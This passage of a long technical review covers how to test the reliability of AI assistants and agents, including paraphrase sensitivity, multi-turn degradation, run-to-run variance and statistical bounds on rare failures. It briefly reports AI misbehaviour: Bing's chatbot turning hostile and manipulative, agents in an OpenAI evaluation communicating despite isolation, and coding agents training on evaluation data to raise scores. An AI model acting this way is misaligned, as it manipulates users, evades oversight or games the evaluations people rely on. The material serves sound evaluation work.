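Wording seems to matter much more for rare failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, wrote 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests and estimated how often small open models would comply. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 paraphrases. A typical paraphrase would change the probability less, but a tester who tried only the original would have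 concluded that the model was safe on this request.

The paraphrases need checking because they can change the meaning of a request. In one of Rabanser and colleagues' examples, a customer with "3 checked bags" becomes one with "a few bags with me---three total". An agent that then books no checked bags has arguably understood the customer correctly. The example comes from a stronger style of rewriting than they used for their main results.

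Translation can also distort test scores. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found that scoring each answer option by its best paraphrase instead of its original phrasing narrowed the gap between models' English and Spanish scores by 1.5 to 2.5 points on one family of science questions. Part of the apparent weakness in Spanish therefore came from how the answers were phrased. One useful control is to translate the English questions into another language and back. If the score falls on the resulting English, translation caused at least some of the loss. For testing a live service, messages from real speakers of the language are better than translations because they also contain local names, slang and mixtures of languages.

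### Longer conversations

Short tests can miss problems with long conversations, as happened with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Soon after its preview opened in February 2023, users published long chats in which it invented facts, became hostile and declared its love for them. In one, as Rabanser and colleagues recount, it tried to convince a user that he was unhappily married and should leave his spouse. Microsoft reported that the chatbot's tone could go wrong in chats of 15 or more questions, and soon limited each chat to five questions.

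Safeguards can weaken too. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. It said ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. A safety test with only one alarming message can't detect this.

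Models can make mistakes even in short conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 tasks that models normally receive in one message and split each across several. One problem concerns a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and asks how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before he is ready, then adds one fact per message. If the melting comes last, a model that answers before then will say three hours instead of the correct five.

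Laban and colleagues tested each task in its original form, split into pieces listed in a single message, and with those pieces spread over a conversation. They ran each version ten times with each of 15 models, for more than 200,000 simulated conversations. With the list, models achieved 95% of their original performance, so the rewording did little harm. When the pieces arrived one at a time, average performance fell by 39%, even though a conversation counted as a success as soon as any attempt was correct.

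Most of the loss came from inconsistency. For each task, Laban and colleagues used the 90th percentile of the ten scores to measure the model's ability, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles to measure its unreliability. Ability fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. Models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early and then stick to it. Lowering the temperature to zero did not solve the problem. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting the information across just two messages was enough to cause it.

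The simulated users, unusually, revealed exactly one fact at a time, and Laban and colleagues do not claim that the conversations represent real ones. But they suspect that the loss is larger in real conversations, because the simulated users had always given all the necessary information by the end and real users may not.

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, repeated the experiment with systems that look up documents before answering, and found the same pattern. Across ten models and 1.5 million simulated conversations, answer quality fell by 11.7% on average and unreliability rose by 47%. The tasks and scoring differ from Laban and colleagues', so the smaller drop does not mean models have improved. For some systems, much of the loss also appeared when the clues came as a list in one message, which means the new wording had disrupted the document search.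 The search method that scored best on single questions also lost the most in conversation.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used follow-up questions from real patients. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question to 59.0 on the second follow-up. The follow-up questions may just be harder, and the paper included no one-message versions for comparison.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models have the ability but misjudge what the user wants. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to respond in conversation as they would to a complete request, and recovered 92% to 100% of their one-message performance, which supports the view that the models already had the ability. The result also means that a high score on complete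 requests does little to predict what users will get if they explain themselves gradually.

Gradual explanation and conversation length need separate tests. The three versions in Laban and colleagues' experiment work well for testing gradual explanation, because the list version shows whether the rewording caused a drop in performance. To test length, the tester can put the same complete request at the end of ordinary conversations of 10, 50 and 100 messages.

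### Memory, old sessions and changing tool results

Many assistants keep notes about their users, and these notes can be wrong or out of date. The shop's assistant should still behave sensibly if its notes say that a customer owns a lamp the customer has since returned. The tester can run the same request with no notes, a correct note, an outdated note and an irrelevant one. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested how well seven models used evidence from earlier in a user's history when the state of the conversation varied. GPT-5 was nearly stable and answered 76 of 100 questions successfully in all three conditions, while five open models got much worse. A company that changes models should therefore repeat its memory tests.

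Resumed sessions combine old text with a system that may have changed. A customer may return after a week to a conversation that quotes last week's price. Software can also treat idle sessions differently from active ones. For example, a bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, affected only stale sessions. To test resumed sessions, a tester saves a session halfway through, changes a price, a tool or the model version, and reopens it. Rabanser and colleagues note that existing benchmarks last only minutes and list recovery from saved sessions as an open research problem, so most teams will have to write these tests themselves.

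The usual method for tools is fault injection, in which the tester deliberately makes some calls fail. Rabanser and colleagues applied faults to 20% of calls, mainly timeouts, server errors, rate limits and lost connections. In a separate test, they changed the results' format, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM", and renamed some fields. Most models handled both almost perfectly.

The result for faults may be less reassuring than it sounds. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the software retries a failed call up to three times, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the experiment followed this pseudocode, only 10.5% of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 2% of all calls, would have reached the agent. Most of the faults were also obvious. An agent can easily recognise a timeout, but it gets no warning when a tool returns yesterday's stock level. The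 tester can check for this by changing one fact in a recorded tool result, such as the number of lamps in stock, and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Updates and users who learn

The model behind a label such as OpenAI's "chat-latest" can change without any action by the customer, so evidence about it goes out of date. Hsu and colleagues propose giving every reliability claim an expiry date and a list of changes that cancel it sooner, including model updates, new tools and wider credentials. They distinguish these from changes that require repeating only some tests. If the provider offers a version with a fixed name, using it avoids unannounced model changes until the provider withdraws it. Otherwise, the tester can run a small set of requests every day, several times each, and compare the results with earlier ones. This also catches harness changes that nobody reported to the test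 team.

Users also learn which phrases work, share them, and give a system longer tasks once they trust it. They retry when they don't like an answer. If the shop's assistant wrongly approves a refund in 1% of attempts, a customer who opens 20 separate chats has an 18% chance of getting one (1 − 0.99^20), assuming the attempts are independent. A customer who finds a phrase that works can do much better, and so can everyone who hears about it. Fixed test messages miss this, so testers need people or simulated users who read each reply and adjust their next attempt. They also need to replace old test messages with recent ones from production.

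### Many agents at once

An agent that works well alone may fail when others are working on the same data. Two refund agents could each check the same order, see that the shop hasn't refunded it, and send the money. Neither would make this mistake if tested alone. With 1,000 agents, there are 499,500 pairs that could interfere, so a test with two agents may not show much about how a busy service behaves.

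Agents can also pass on errors. Rabanser and colleagues warn that one agent can invent a fact and the next can accept it as a premise. Having several agents vote helps less when they make the same mistakes, as agents that share training data often do. If three agents are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time.

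Testers should also check whether agents have contact with each other that the design does not allow. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation that were supposed to be isolated communicated and acted together, according to an investigation that METR, an independent evaluator, published in August 2026. Testers should run a realistic number of agents on a copy of the shared data and examine the combined result as well as each agent's record.

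### Why no test can cover every combination

Testing each difference separately misses failures that occur only when two or more differences are combined. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had models edit documents and then reverse each edit, which should restore the original. With GPT-5.4 and a 1,000-token document, similarity to the original was 97.3% after two edits and 91.4% after 20. With a 10,000-token document, it was 90.1% after two edits. If the effects of document size and number of edits simply added up, the larger document would score about 84% after 20 edits, but it scored 59.9%.

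The table at the start of this section lists nine differences. Document size is a tenth, and if each can take five values, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At one cent a run, trying each combination once would cost about $98,000, and a system that gives varying answers needs more than one run of each.

Pairwise selection is a standard way to choose a much smaller set. It guarantees that any two values of different conditions appear together in at least one test. With three conditions of two values each, four tests are enough instead of eight:

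| Test | Language | Conversation | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | Short | Empty |
| 2 | English | Long | Full |
| 3 | Portuguese | Short | Full |
| 4 | Portuguese | Long | Empty |

The tests cover every pair of conditions, including Portuguese with a long conversation and Portuguese with a full memory. But no test combines all three, so the tests would miss a failure that occurs only when all three are present.

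The reduction in tests grows quickly with more conditions. Ten conditions with five values each have 1,125 pairs of values, and 50 well-chosen tests can cover them all. The same conditions have 15,000 possible groups of three values. Each test contains 120 of these, so 50 tests cover at most 6,000 and leave at least 60% untried.

Pairwise selection can also miss random failures. In a set of 50 tests, each pair of values appears only twice on average. If a pair causes a failure in one run out of 100, two runs will miss it 98% of the time. The method was designed for software that fails every time certain conditions occur, so generative systems need many runs of each test. It also treats all values as equally important, although most customers may write short messages in English. Testers should therefore add the combinations that are most common in the logs, and any in which a failure would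 be especially costly, such as a long conversation with an agent that can issue refunds.

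## Measuring how much results vary between runs

A score from one run of each task depends partly on chance. Before comparing two versions of a system, a tester needs to know how much the score varies by chance alone. Testers usually run every task several times, separate the variation within each task from the differences between tasks, and calculate an uncertainty interval for the score. They choose the number of runs based on the smallest change they need to detect.

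Bjarnason and colleagues measured the variation on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 software repairs. They paired three models with two harnesses to make six agents, and tested each agent at two temperatures. Each of the twelve set-ups ran through all 500 tasks in ten separate rounds. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between a set-up's best and worst rounds. One agent solved 21.4% of the tasks in its worst round and 26.4% in its best, and someone who saw only those two scores would probably think they came from different agents.

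With the temperature set to zero, scores varied at least as much as they did at the models' usual temperatures, and one agent's average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

### Making the repeats comparable

Every repeat has to start from the same state. If the shop's agent refunds an order in the first run and the order is still marked as refunded when the second begins, the agent faces a different task. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work in 23 real business applications. It restored each application to a saved state before every run and kept the software versions, settings and starting data the same.

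The tester also needs a rule for runs that break for reasons unrelated to the agent. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia et al., 2026) excluded runs in which the account had run out of credit, the test environment had crashed or the agent had made no tool calls. This makes sense for comparing agents, but a tester who wants to predict what customers will experience should count a crash as a failure whatever caused it. The tester should write the rule down before seeing any results, because it is easy to find an excuse to exclude a disappointing run afterwards.

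### Separating the two kinds of variation

Suppose an evaluation has N tasks and the tester runs each one m times. Let yᵢⱼ be the score of run j on task i: 1 for a success, 0 for a failure, or something in between if the grader gives partial credit. Then ȳᵢ is the average score on task i, and ȳ is the overall score. The variance within tasks, W, measures how much repeated runs of the same task differ:

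W = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ)² / (m − 1)

The variance between tasks, B, measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty for this system. The task averages still contain some luck, which the last term removes:

B = Σᵢ (ȳᵢ − ȳ)² / (N − 1) − W/m

The standard error of the score depends on what the tester wants to know. If the question is how the system does on exactly these tasks, only the luck within tasks matters:

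SE = √(W / (N × m))

If the tasks stand for a larger pool of similar requests, the choice of tasks is a source of luck too:

SE = √((B + W/m) / N)

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. The approximation is poor when there are few tasks or the score is close to 0% or 100%.

Sediqin and colleagues ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 long professional tasks. They estimated B at 0.143 and W at 0.040, so 78% of the variance came from differences between tasks.

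| Runs of each task | Standard error for these 87 tasks | Standard error for tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 points | 4.6 points |
| 5 | 1.0 point | 4.2 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.1 points |

More runs soon give a precise score on these 87 tasks, but they do little to predict performance on new ones. Even with unlimited runs, the interval for new tasks would be about 8 points either side of the score. Running 435 different tasks once each, instead of 87 tasks five times, would reduce the standard error for new tasks to 2.1 points, but the tester could no longer separate variation between runs from variation between tasks. Some testers mistakenly treat the 435 runs of 87 tasks as independent results and also get 2.1 points, which is half the correct figure.

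To compare two versions of a system, the tester should run both on the same tasks and, for each task, subtract one version's average score from the other's. The standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √N, where N is the number of tasks. A task that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other, so much of the variation between tasks cancels out.

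### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two systems can have the same score but very different reliability. Suppose assistant A has an 80% chance of success on every task, while assistant B always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Two measures, each averaged over the tasks, distinguish them. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed.

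| | Single-run score | pass@8 | pass^8 | Variance within tasks | Variance between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 80% | over 99.9% | 17% | 0.16 | 0 |
| Assistant B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.16 |

Assistant A's pass^8 is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. When assistant A fails, a second attempt will usually succeed, provided that something can detect the first failure. Retrying doesn't help assistant B, which fails on the same requests every time, but the shop can identify those requests and send them to a person.

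If a task succeeds in c out of m runs, the usual estimates for that task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. With four successes in five runs, pass^2 is 6/10, or 0.6. Squaring the observed 80% success rate would give 0.64, and this shortcut overestimates on average. The formulas need at least k runs of each task, so five runs are too few to calculate pass^8.

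Real agents fall between the two assistants. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run with one harness. Its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. If it had had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, those figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. Devstral-2, a stronger model, solved 63.5% in an average run with the other harness, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

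Pass@k suits tasks where a reliable check can pick out a good attempt, such as code with a thorough set of tests. For an agent that issues refunds, every attempt counts, so pass^k is more relevant. Testers sometimes switch between the two without noticing. A team that reruns only the failed tasks and adds the new successes to its score has measured pass@2. For assistant A, this would raise the score from 80% to 96% with no improvement in the assistant.

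### Why borderline tasks cause most of the variation

If a system can only succeed or fail at a task, and succeeds with probability p, the variance between runs is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Tasks that the system almost always or almost never solves therefore add little variation. An evaluation is noisy when it contains many tasks near the limit of the system's ability, which it solves on some runs and fails on others.

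*CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the results of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, varied little between runs. The model attempted 50 tasks in ordinary desktop software five times, with a different seed each time, at its low reasoning setting. It got the same score all five times on 48 tasks. It fully solved 42 tasks in every run and six in none, and it solved the other two in four runs out of five. The average success rate for a single attempt (pass@1) was 87.2%, and the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts (pass@5) was 88.0%, so extra attempts barely improved the success rate.

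Counting partial credit, four of the five rounds scored 91.6% and one scored 87.6%. That gap equals two tasks out of 50, so both unstable tasks must have failed in the same round. The standard deviation between rounds was 1.8 points, compared with about 1.3 expected if the failures had been independent, though this may be a coincidence. When rounds vary more than expected from the individual task results, the tester should look for a problem that affected a whole round, such as a fault in the model provider's service.

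The same model's scores varied more on a different kind of work. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to make 32 scientific programs run faster and scored them by the share of running time they saved. Over three rounds, the standard deviation was 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview, a model from Tencent, though three rounds give only a rough estimate. Scores can vary more here than in the desktop test because a program can become a little faster or a lot faster, so even a task that the agent always completes can add variation.

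Some of this variation came from the grading. When Liu and colleagues scored the same finished programs again, the overall score changed by about 1.5 points. A tester can check for this by grading saved outputs several times, which is much cheaper than rerunning the agent. Sediqin and colleagues graded saved outputs from 108 tasks five times each and got identical results, so the grading code did not add variation in their study.

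Most of the variation between runs came from a minority of Sediqin and colleagues' 87 tasks. The median task had a standard deviation of only 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 22 tasks whose results changed between pass, partial credit and fail had a standard deviation of 0.350. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them every time.

Five runs can easily miss an unstable task. A task with a 90% success rate has a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row and so looking stable. Sediqin and colleagues repeated 50 of the 87 tasks in a separate set of runs with the same agent. The first set implied that about 13 of the 50 would be unstable, but they found 23. They point out that the result of five runs is only a sample, though the provider's service could also have changed between the two sets.

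Seven other agents had between 9 and 20 unstable tasks among the same 50. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents work by typing commands, five recent agents each passed some runs and failed others on 27% to 42% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 of the 66 tasks in the run used for its recorded score, but it failed 21 of those 43 in at least one of its five runs.

### A measure of consistency

Rabanser and colleagues turn within-task variation into a score for consistency:

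C = (1/N) Σᵢ (2pᵢ − 1)²

Here pᵢ is the share of runs of task i that succeed. A task that always has the same result contributes 1, and one that succeeds half the time contributes 0. Because (2pᵢ − 1)² equals 1 − 4pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the score falls as the within-task variance, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), rises. Assistant A would score 0.36 and assistant B would score 1. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the score is hard to interpret without the success rate.

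With few runs, the measure makes agents look slightly more consistent than they are. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, so a task with a 50% chance of success scores 0.2 on average instead of 0. They also used a temperature of zero wherever the model allowed it, so a service that samples at a higher temperature could be less consistent than their results suggest.

Even so, all 15 models had low outcome consistency. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. On GAIA, the set of research questions, consistency tended to rise or fall steadily from the easiest level to the hardest, although Rabanser and colleagues had thought that tasks of medium difficulty might vary most. A benchmark's difficulty labels are therefore a poor guide to which tasks are borderline for a particular agent, so the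 tester has to find those tasks by repeating runs.

Their framework uses twelve measures to cover consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety. The overall reliability score averages the first three. It improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, rising moderately on the airline help desk and hardly at all on GAIA. They keep safety separate because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic action.

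Some of the measures concern how an agent reaches its result. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA. Aggarwal and colleagues' stable agent also worked differently from run to run. It cleaned up a list of film titles in a spreadsheet correctly all five times, but sent its actions in two to seven batches. The two-batch run took 40 seconds and the seven-batch run took 97. The difference matters to anyone who has to predict costs or audit what the agent did, though not to users who care only about the spreadsheet.

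### Choosing the number of runs

The number of runs should follow from the smallest change that would alter a decision. If a company would hold back an update that lost 2 points but not one that lost half a point, its evaluation has to detect 2 points. The number of rounds for each version is approximately:

n = 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) × s / Δ)²

Δ is the change to detect and s is the standard deviation between rounds. z₁ depends on how often the tester will accept a false alarm, and z₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting a real change of size Δ. The conventional choices of a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power give z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84. The formula then simplifies to about 16s²/Δ², so detecting a change half as large takes four times as many rounds.

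Bjarnason and colleagues calculated the numbers for SWE-bench Verified, using the smallest, median and largest standard deviations from their twelve set-ups.

| Change to detect | Rounds if s is 0.7 points | Rounds if s is 1.5 points | Rounds if s is 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the median case, detecting a 2-point change takes 9 rounds per agent, and detecting a 1-point change takes 36. Each round has 500 tasks, so comparing two agents takes 9,000 runs for a 2-point change and 36,000 for a 1-point change. Detecting a 3-point drop, about the size of one that Anthropic missed before a Claude Code release, would take four rounds of each version. Raising the statistical power from 80% to 95% increases the number of rounds needed for a 2-point change from 9 to 15.

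The smallest numbers in the table call for some caution because the formula assumes that the tester already knows s. A single round isn't enough to estimate s, so the estimate has to come from earlier rounds of the same evaluation. The calculation also covers only chance variation within these 500 tasks, so an agent that is reliably 2 points better on them might not be better on other repairs.

The comparison would need the same total number of runs with a smaller set of tasks. With 50 similar tasks instead of 500, the standard deviation between rounds would be √10 times as large, so the tester would need ten times as many rounds.

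Many teams care about one task rather than hundreds. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. They scored each finished program by the probability that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. In the main experiment, they ran each of three agents with each of two models 52 times, for a total of 312 runs.

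Repeated runs of the same agent and model differed more than the agents did on average. Excluding runs that broke the rules, the typical standard deviation for one combination of agent and model was 0.0107, while the averages of all six combinations were within 0.0095 of each other. In a comparison of two agents on the same model with three runs each, the worse agent would have come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. In a later experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran the same agents on a larger model. Detecting the biggest difference between agents would have taken about 39 runs of each agent on that model, and 113 on a smaller model from the same family. They warn that these numbers are too low for general planning because they chose the biggest difference after seeing the data.

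The larger model was better by 0.0091 on average, and the difference was clear from 52 runs of each agent. But a team that ran each model once would have preferred the smaller one 28% of the time.

A few runs were more useful for getting a good program than for ranking agents. Using a separate set of flights to choose the best of three attempts raised the typical result by 0.0081, almost as much as switching to the larger model. However, the attempts need to be checked for rule violations first. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on data, for example by training on the file meant for evaluation, including the seven with the highest scores. A team that chose its program by score alone would probably have picked one that broke the rules.

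Small evaluations can still catch large problems. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) describe testing their coding agent every night with a benchmark whose public version has 16 scenarios, each with two simulated users. They report little variation between runs, but another team would have to measure its own variation before relying on so few scenarios. It should also expect false alarms, because a nightly comparison with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag a change about once every 20 nights even when nothing has changed.

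### Noise from the test machines

Repeated runs can produce consistent scores that are all wrong. If every run takes place on a machine with too little memory, the average will converge on a score that is too low, and the interval around it will not show the problem.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the public leaderboard. Anthropic's system gave each task the recommended memory and processor power and immediately stopped any task that needed more, while the leaderboard's system allowed short peaks. Anthropic then tested the same Claude model with the same harness under six settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limits. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without limits than under strict enforcement.

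The gain came mainly from the extra memory making some tasks easier, rather than from preventing crashes. Raising the limit to three times the recommendation cut failures of the test machines from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but success rates stayed within the noise because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit altogether cut these failures by another 1.6 points and raised success by almost 4 points. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large collection of standard software, which uses up all the memory under a strict limit before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory, so the limit affects which model looks better.

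The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. A difference in machines could therefore produce a change so small that, by Bjarnason and colleagues' figures, a tester would need more than nine rounds of each agent to detect it.

Time limits can also affect scores, since an agent completes fewer steps if the model responds slowly. Anthropic's engineers noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, probably because the service slows down when it is busy, but they did not measure this formally. Ten rounds in one afternoon share the same conditions, so their standard deviation can be too small. Anthropic recommends spreading runs over several days and times of day.

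Faster equipment does not always make results more consistent. Aggarwal and colleagues repeated their test of GPT-6 Astra with a system that returned a screenshot within 28 milliseconds of an action, instead of the usual two to three seconds. Sometimes the screenshot showed the screen before a menu or window had opened. The number of tasks with the same score in all five runs fell from 48 to 45, and the average task took about ten seconds longer.

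For public benchmarks, Anthropic suggests specifying both the memory each task is guaranteed and a higher limit at which the system stops the task. The gap should be wide enough to allow short peaks in memory use but narrow enough not to change the score noticeably. Until benchmarks standardise this, Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the set-ups are known to match. A company testing its own agent can copy the memory and time limits of its production machines.

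## Working out how many tests a rare failure needs

Suppose a company tests its AI assistant on 1,000 requests before release, and every answer is acceptable. The assistant's failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 failures a day if the service handled 10 million requests a day. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the company would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

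### From a failure rate to a number of tests

If each request fails with probability p, independently of the others, one request succeeds with probability 1 − p and N requests all succeed with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

N requests with a failure rate of p produce N × p failures on average. At a rate of one in a million, a million requests produce one failure on average but have only a 63% chance of producing at least one.

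| True failure rate | Chance that 1,000 tests show a failure | Expected failures a day at 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 0.3% | 95% | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 63% | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 10 |

After n tests without a failure, the tester has the opposite problem and wants the highest failure rate that is still believable. The usual convention is to take the rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

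(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug safety, where it gives an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had. The exact limit, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives for small medical studies, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 1,000 tests it is 0.299%, very close to the rule's 0.3%. For ten tests it is 26%, and the rule gives a slightly too cautious 30%.

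The bound means that an assistant with a failure rate above 0.3% would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. It does not estimate the actual rate, which might be zero. Testers who want 99% confidence can replace the 3 with 4.6. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many records in a collection match a description, uses 2.3, for 90% confidence.

If some tests fail, the bound rises, and the 3 becomes about 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. A tester who wants to allow for one failure and still rule out a rate above one in a million should plan 4.7 million tests from the start, because adding tests after each disappointing result gives a bad system extra chances to pass.

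Fixing the fault produces a different system from the one already tested. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. With a language model, a new sentence in the system prompt can affect answers unrelated to the original fault, so the count of clean tests has to restart from zero.

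### What the rule of three assumes

The bound applies only to requests like the ones in the tests. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same software can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate from one environment to another. Suppose that 5% of an assistant's real requests are of a kind missing from its 1,000 tests, such as long conversations. The tests give no upper bound on the failure rate for that 5%, so the overall rate could be as high as 5.3%.

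A set of tests that looks complete can also have gaps. If 50 of the 1,000 test requests were in Portuguese, the bound for Portuguese speakers is about 6%, even though the bound for all users is 0.3%.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. Twenty paraphrases of one question are likely to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than twenty different questions. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they treat one patient several times. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* reports on trials in which children had several applications of varnish and none had a related adverse event. A standard adjustment for such repeats is:

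effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of tests in each group of similar ones, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With no adverse events, the researchers could not estimate the correlation from their data, so they calculated the bound for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. A tester with 50 questions in 20 paraphrases each can do the same:

| Correlation between paraphrases | Effective number of tests | Upper bound on the failure rate |
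|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 50 | 6% |

Testing risky requests more often than they occur in production also reduces the effective number of tests. Suppose risky requests make up 10% of traffic but half of the 1,000 tests. To calculate the overall failure rate, the tester must then give each ordinary request nine times the weight of a risky one. A common formula divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares, which gives about 610 effective tests and a bound of roughly 0.5%. Testing more risky requests can still be worthwhile, because the tests are more likely to find a failure if those requests do fail more often than ordinary ones.

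### Risk spread over many prompts or concentrated in a few

Two assistants can have the same average failure rate but fail in different ways, as assistants A and B did earlier. If the rate is one in 100,000, the first might have a tiny risk on every prompt, while the second fails every time on one prompt in 100,000 and never on the rest.

Suppose the tester can do 300,000 runs. Running 1,000 prompts 300 times each has a 95% chance of finding a failure in the first assistant but only a 1% chance in the second, because the 1,000 prompts probably don't include one that triggers the failure. Running 300,000 different prompts once each has a 95% chance with both assistants. So if the tester has enough realistic prompts, using a new one for each run is safer.

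After a failure, it is useful to run the same prompt another 100 times. The first assistant will almost certainly succeed every time, while the second will fail every time. The company can then decide whether to look for a fault in one subject or add a check on every answer.

Real models fall between these extremes. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested two small open models on 5,694 prompts from AIR-Bench, a collection of requests that test safety rules. They ran every prompt 5 times, then 150 times in a separate experiment.

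| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure, 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure, 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |

The extra runs barely changed the overall failure rate, but they doubled the number of prompts on which Qwen failed at least once and more than tripled the number for Gemma. Qwen failed at least once in 150 runs on 27% of the prompts, and on those prompts it failed in about 28% of runs on average. If it had had the same 7.5% risk on every prompt, it would have failed at least once on about 1,840 prompts within 5 runs and on practically all prompts within 150. If it had always failed on some prompts and never on others, the extra runs would have found no new failing prompts.

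Of the 4,923 prompts on which Qwen had five clean runs, 790 produced a failure in the longer experiment. To find these without running every prompt 150 times, Broadwater and Broadwater trained a small program on the results of the short runs to rank the remaining prompts by risk. The top tenth contained 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice.

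A much simpler method worked nearly as well for Qwen. Ranking prompts by their similarity to the nearest known failures put 24% of the hidden failures in the top tenth. For Qwen, choosing the longest prompts first was worse than choosing at random, though it helped with Gemma.

### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing and the definition of a failure

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026), an earlier study, also used repeated runs. Its method is named after engineering tests that repeatedly stress a product to expose its weaknesses sooner. Broadwater chose 90 prompts, five from each of 18 AIR-Bench risk categories such as fraud and privacy, and ran each one 100 times at temperature zero with four models. GPT-4o mini labelled every response.

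All four models, which also included GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B, failed some of the time. For the other two, Broadwater calculated the rate under three definitions of failure:

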